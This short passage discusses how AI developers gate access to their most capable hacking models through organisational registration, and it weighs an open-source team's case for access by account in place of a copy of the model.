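OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. They set this up without the board Stanford proposed. But Z.ai complained that closed-model companies control which organisations get access. Outside reviewers could have argued for admitting a small open-source team whose software millions of people use. The developer would have risked much less by agreeing if the team received an account instead of a copy of the model.
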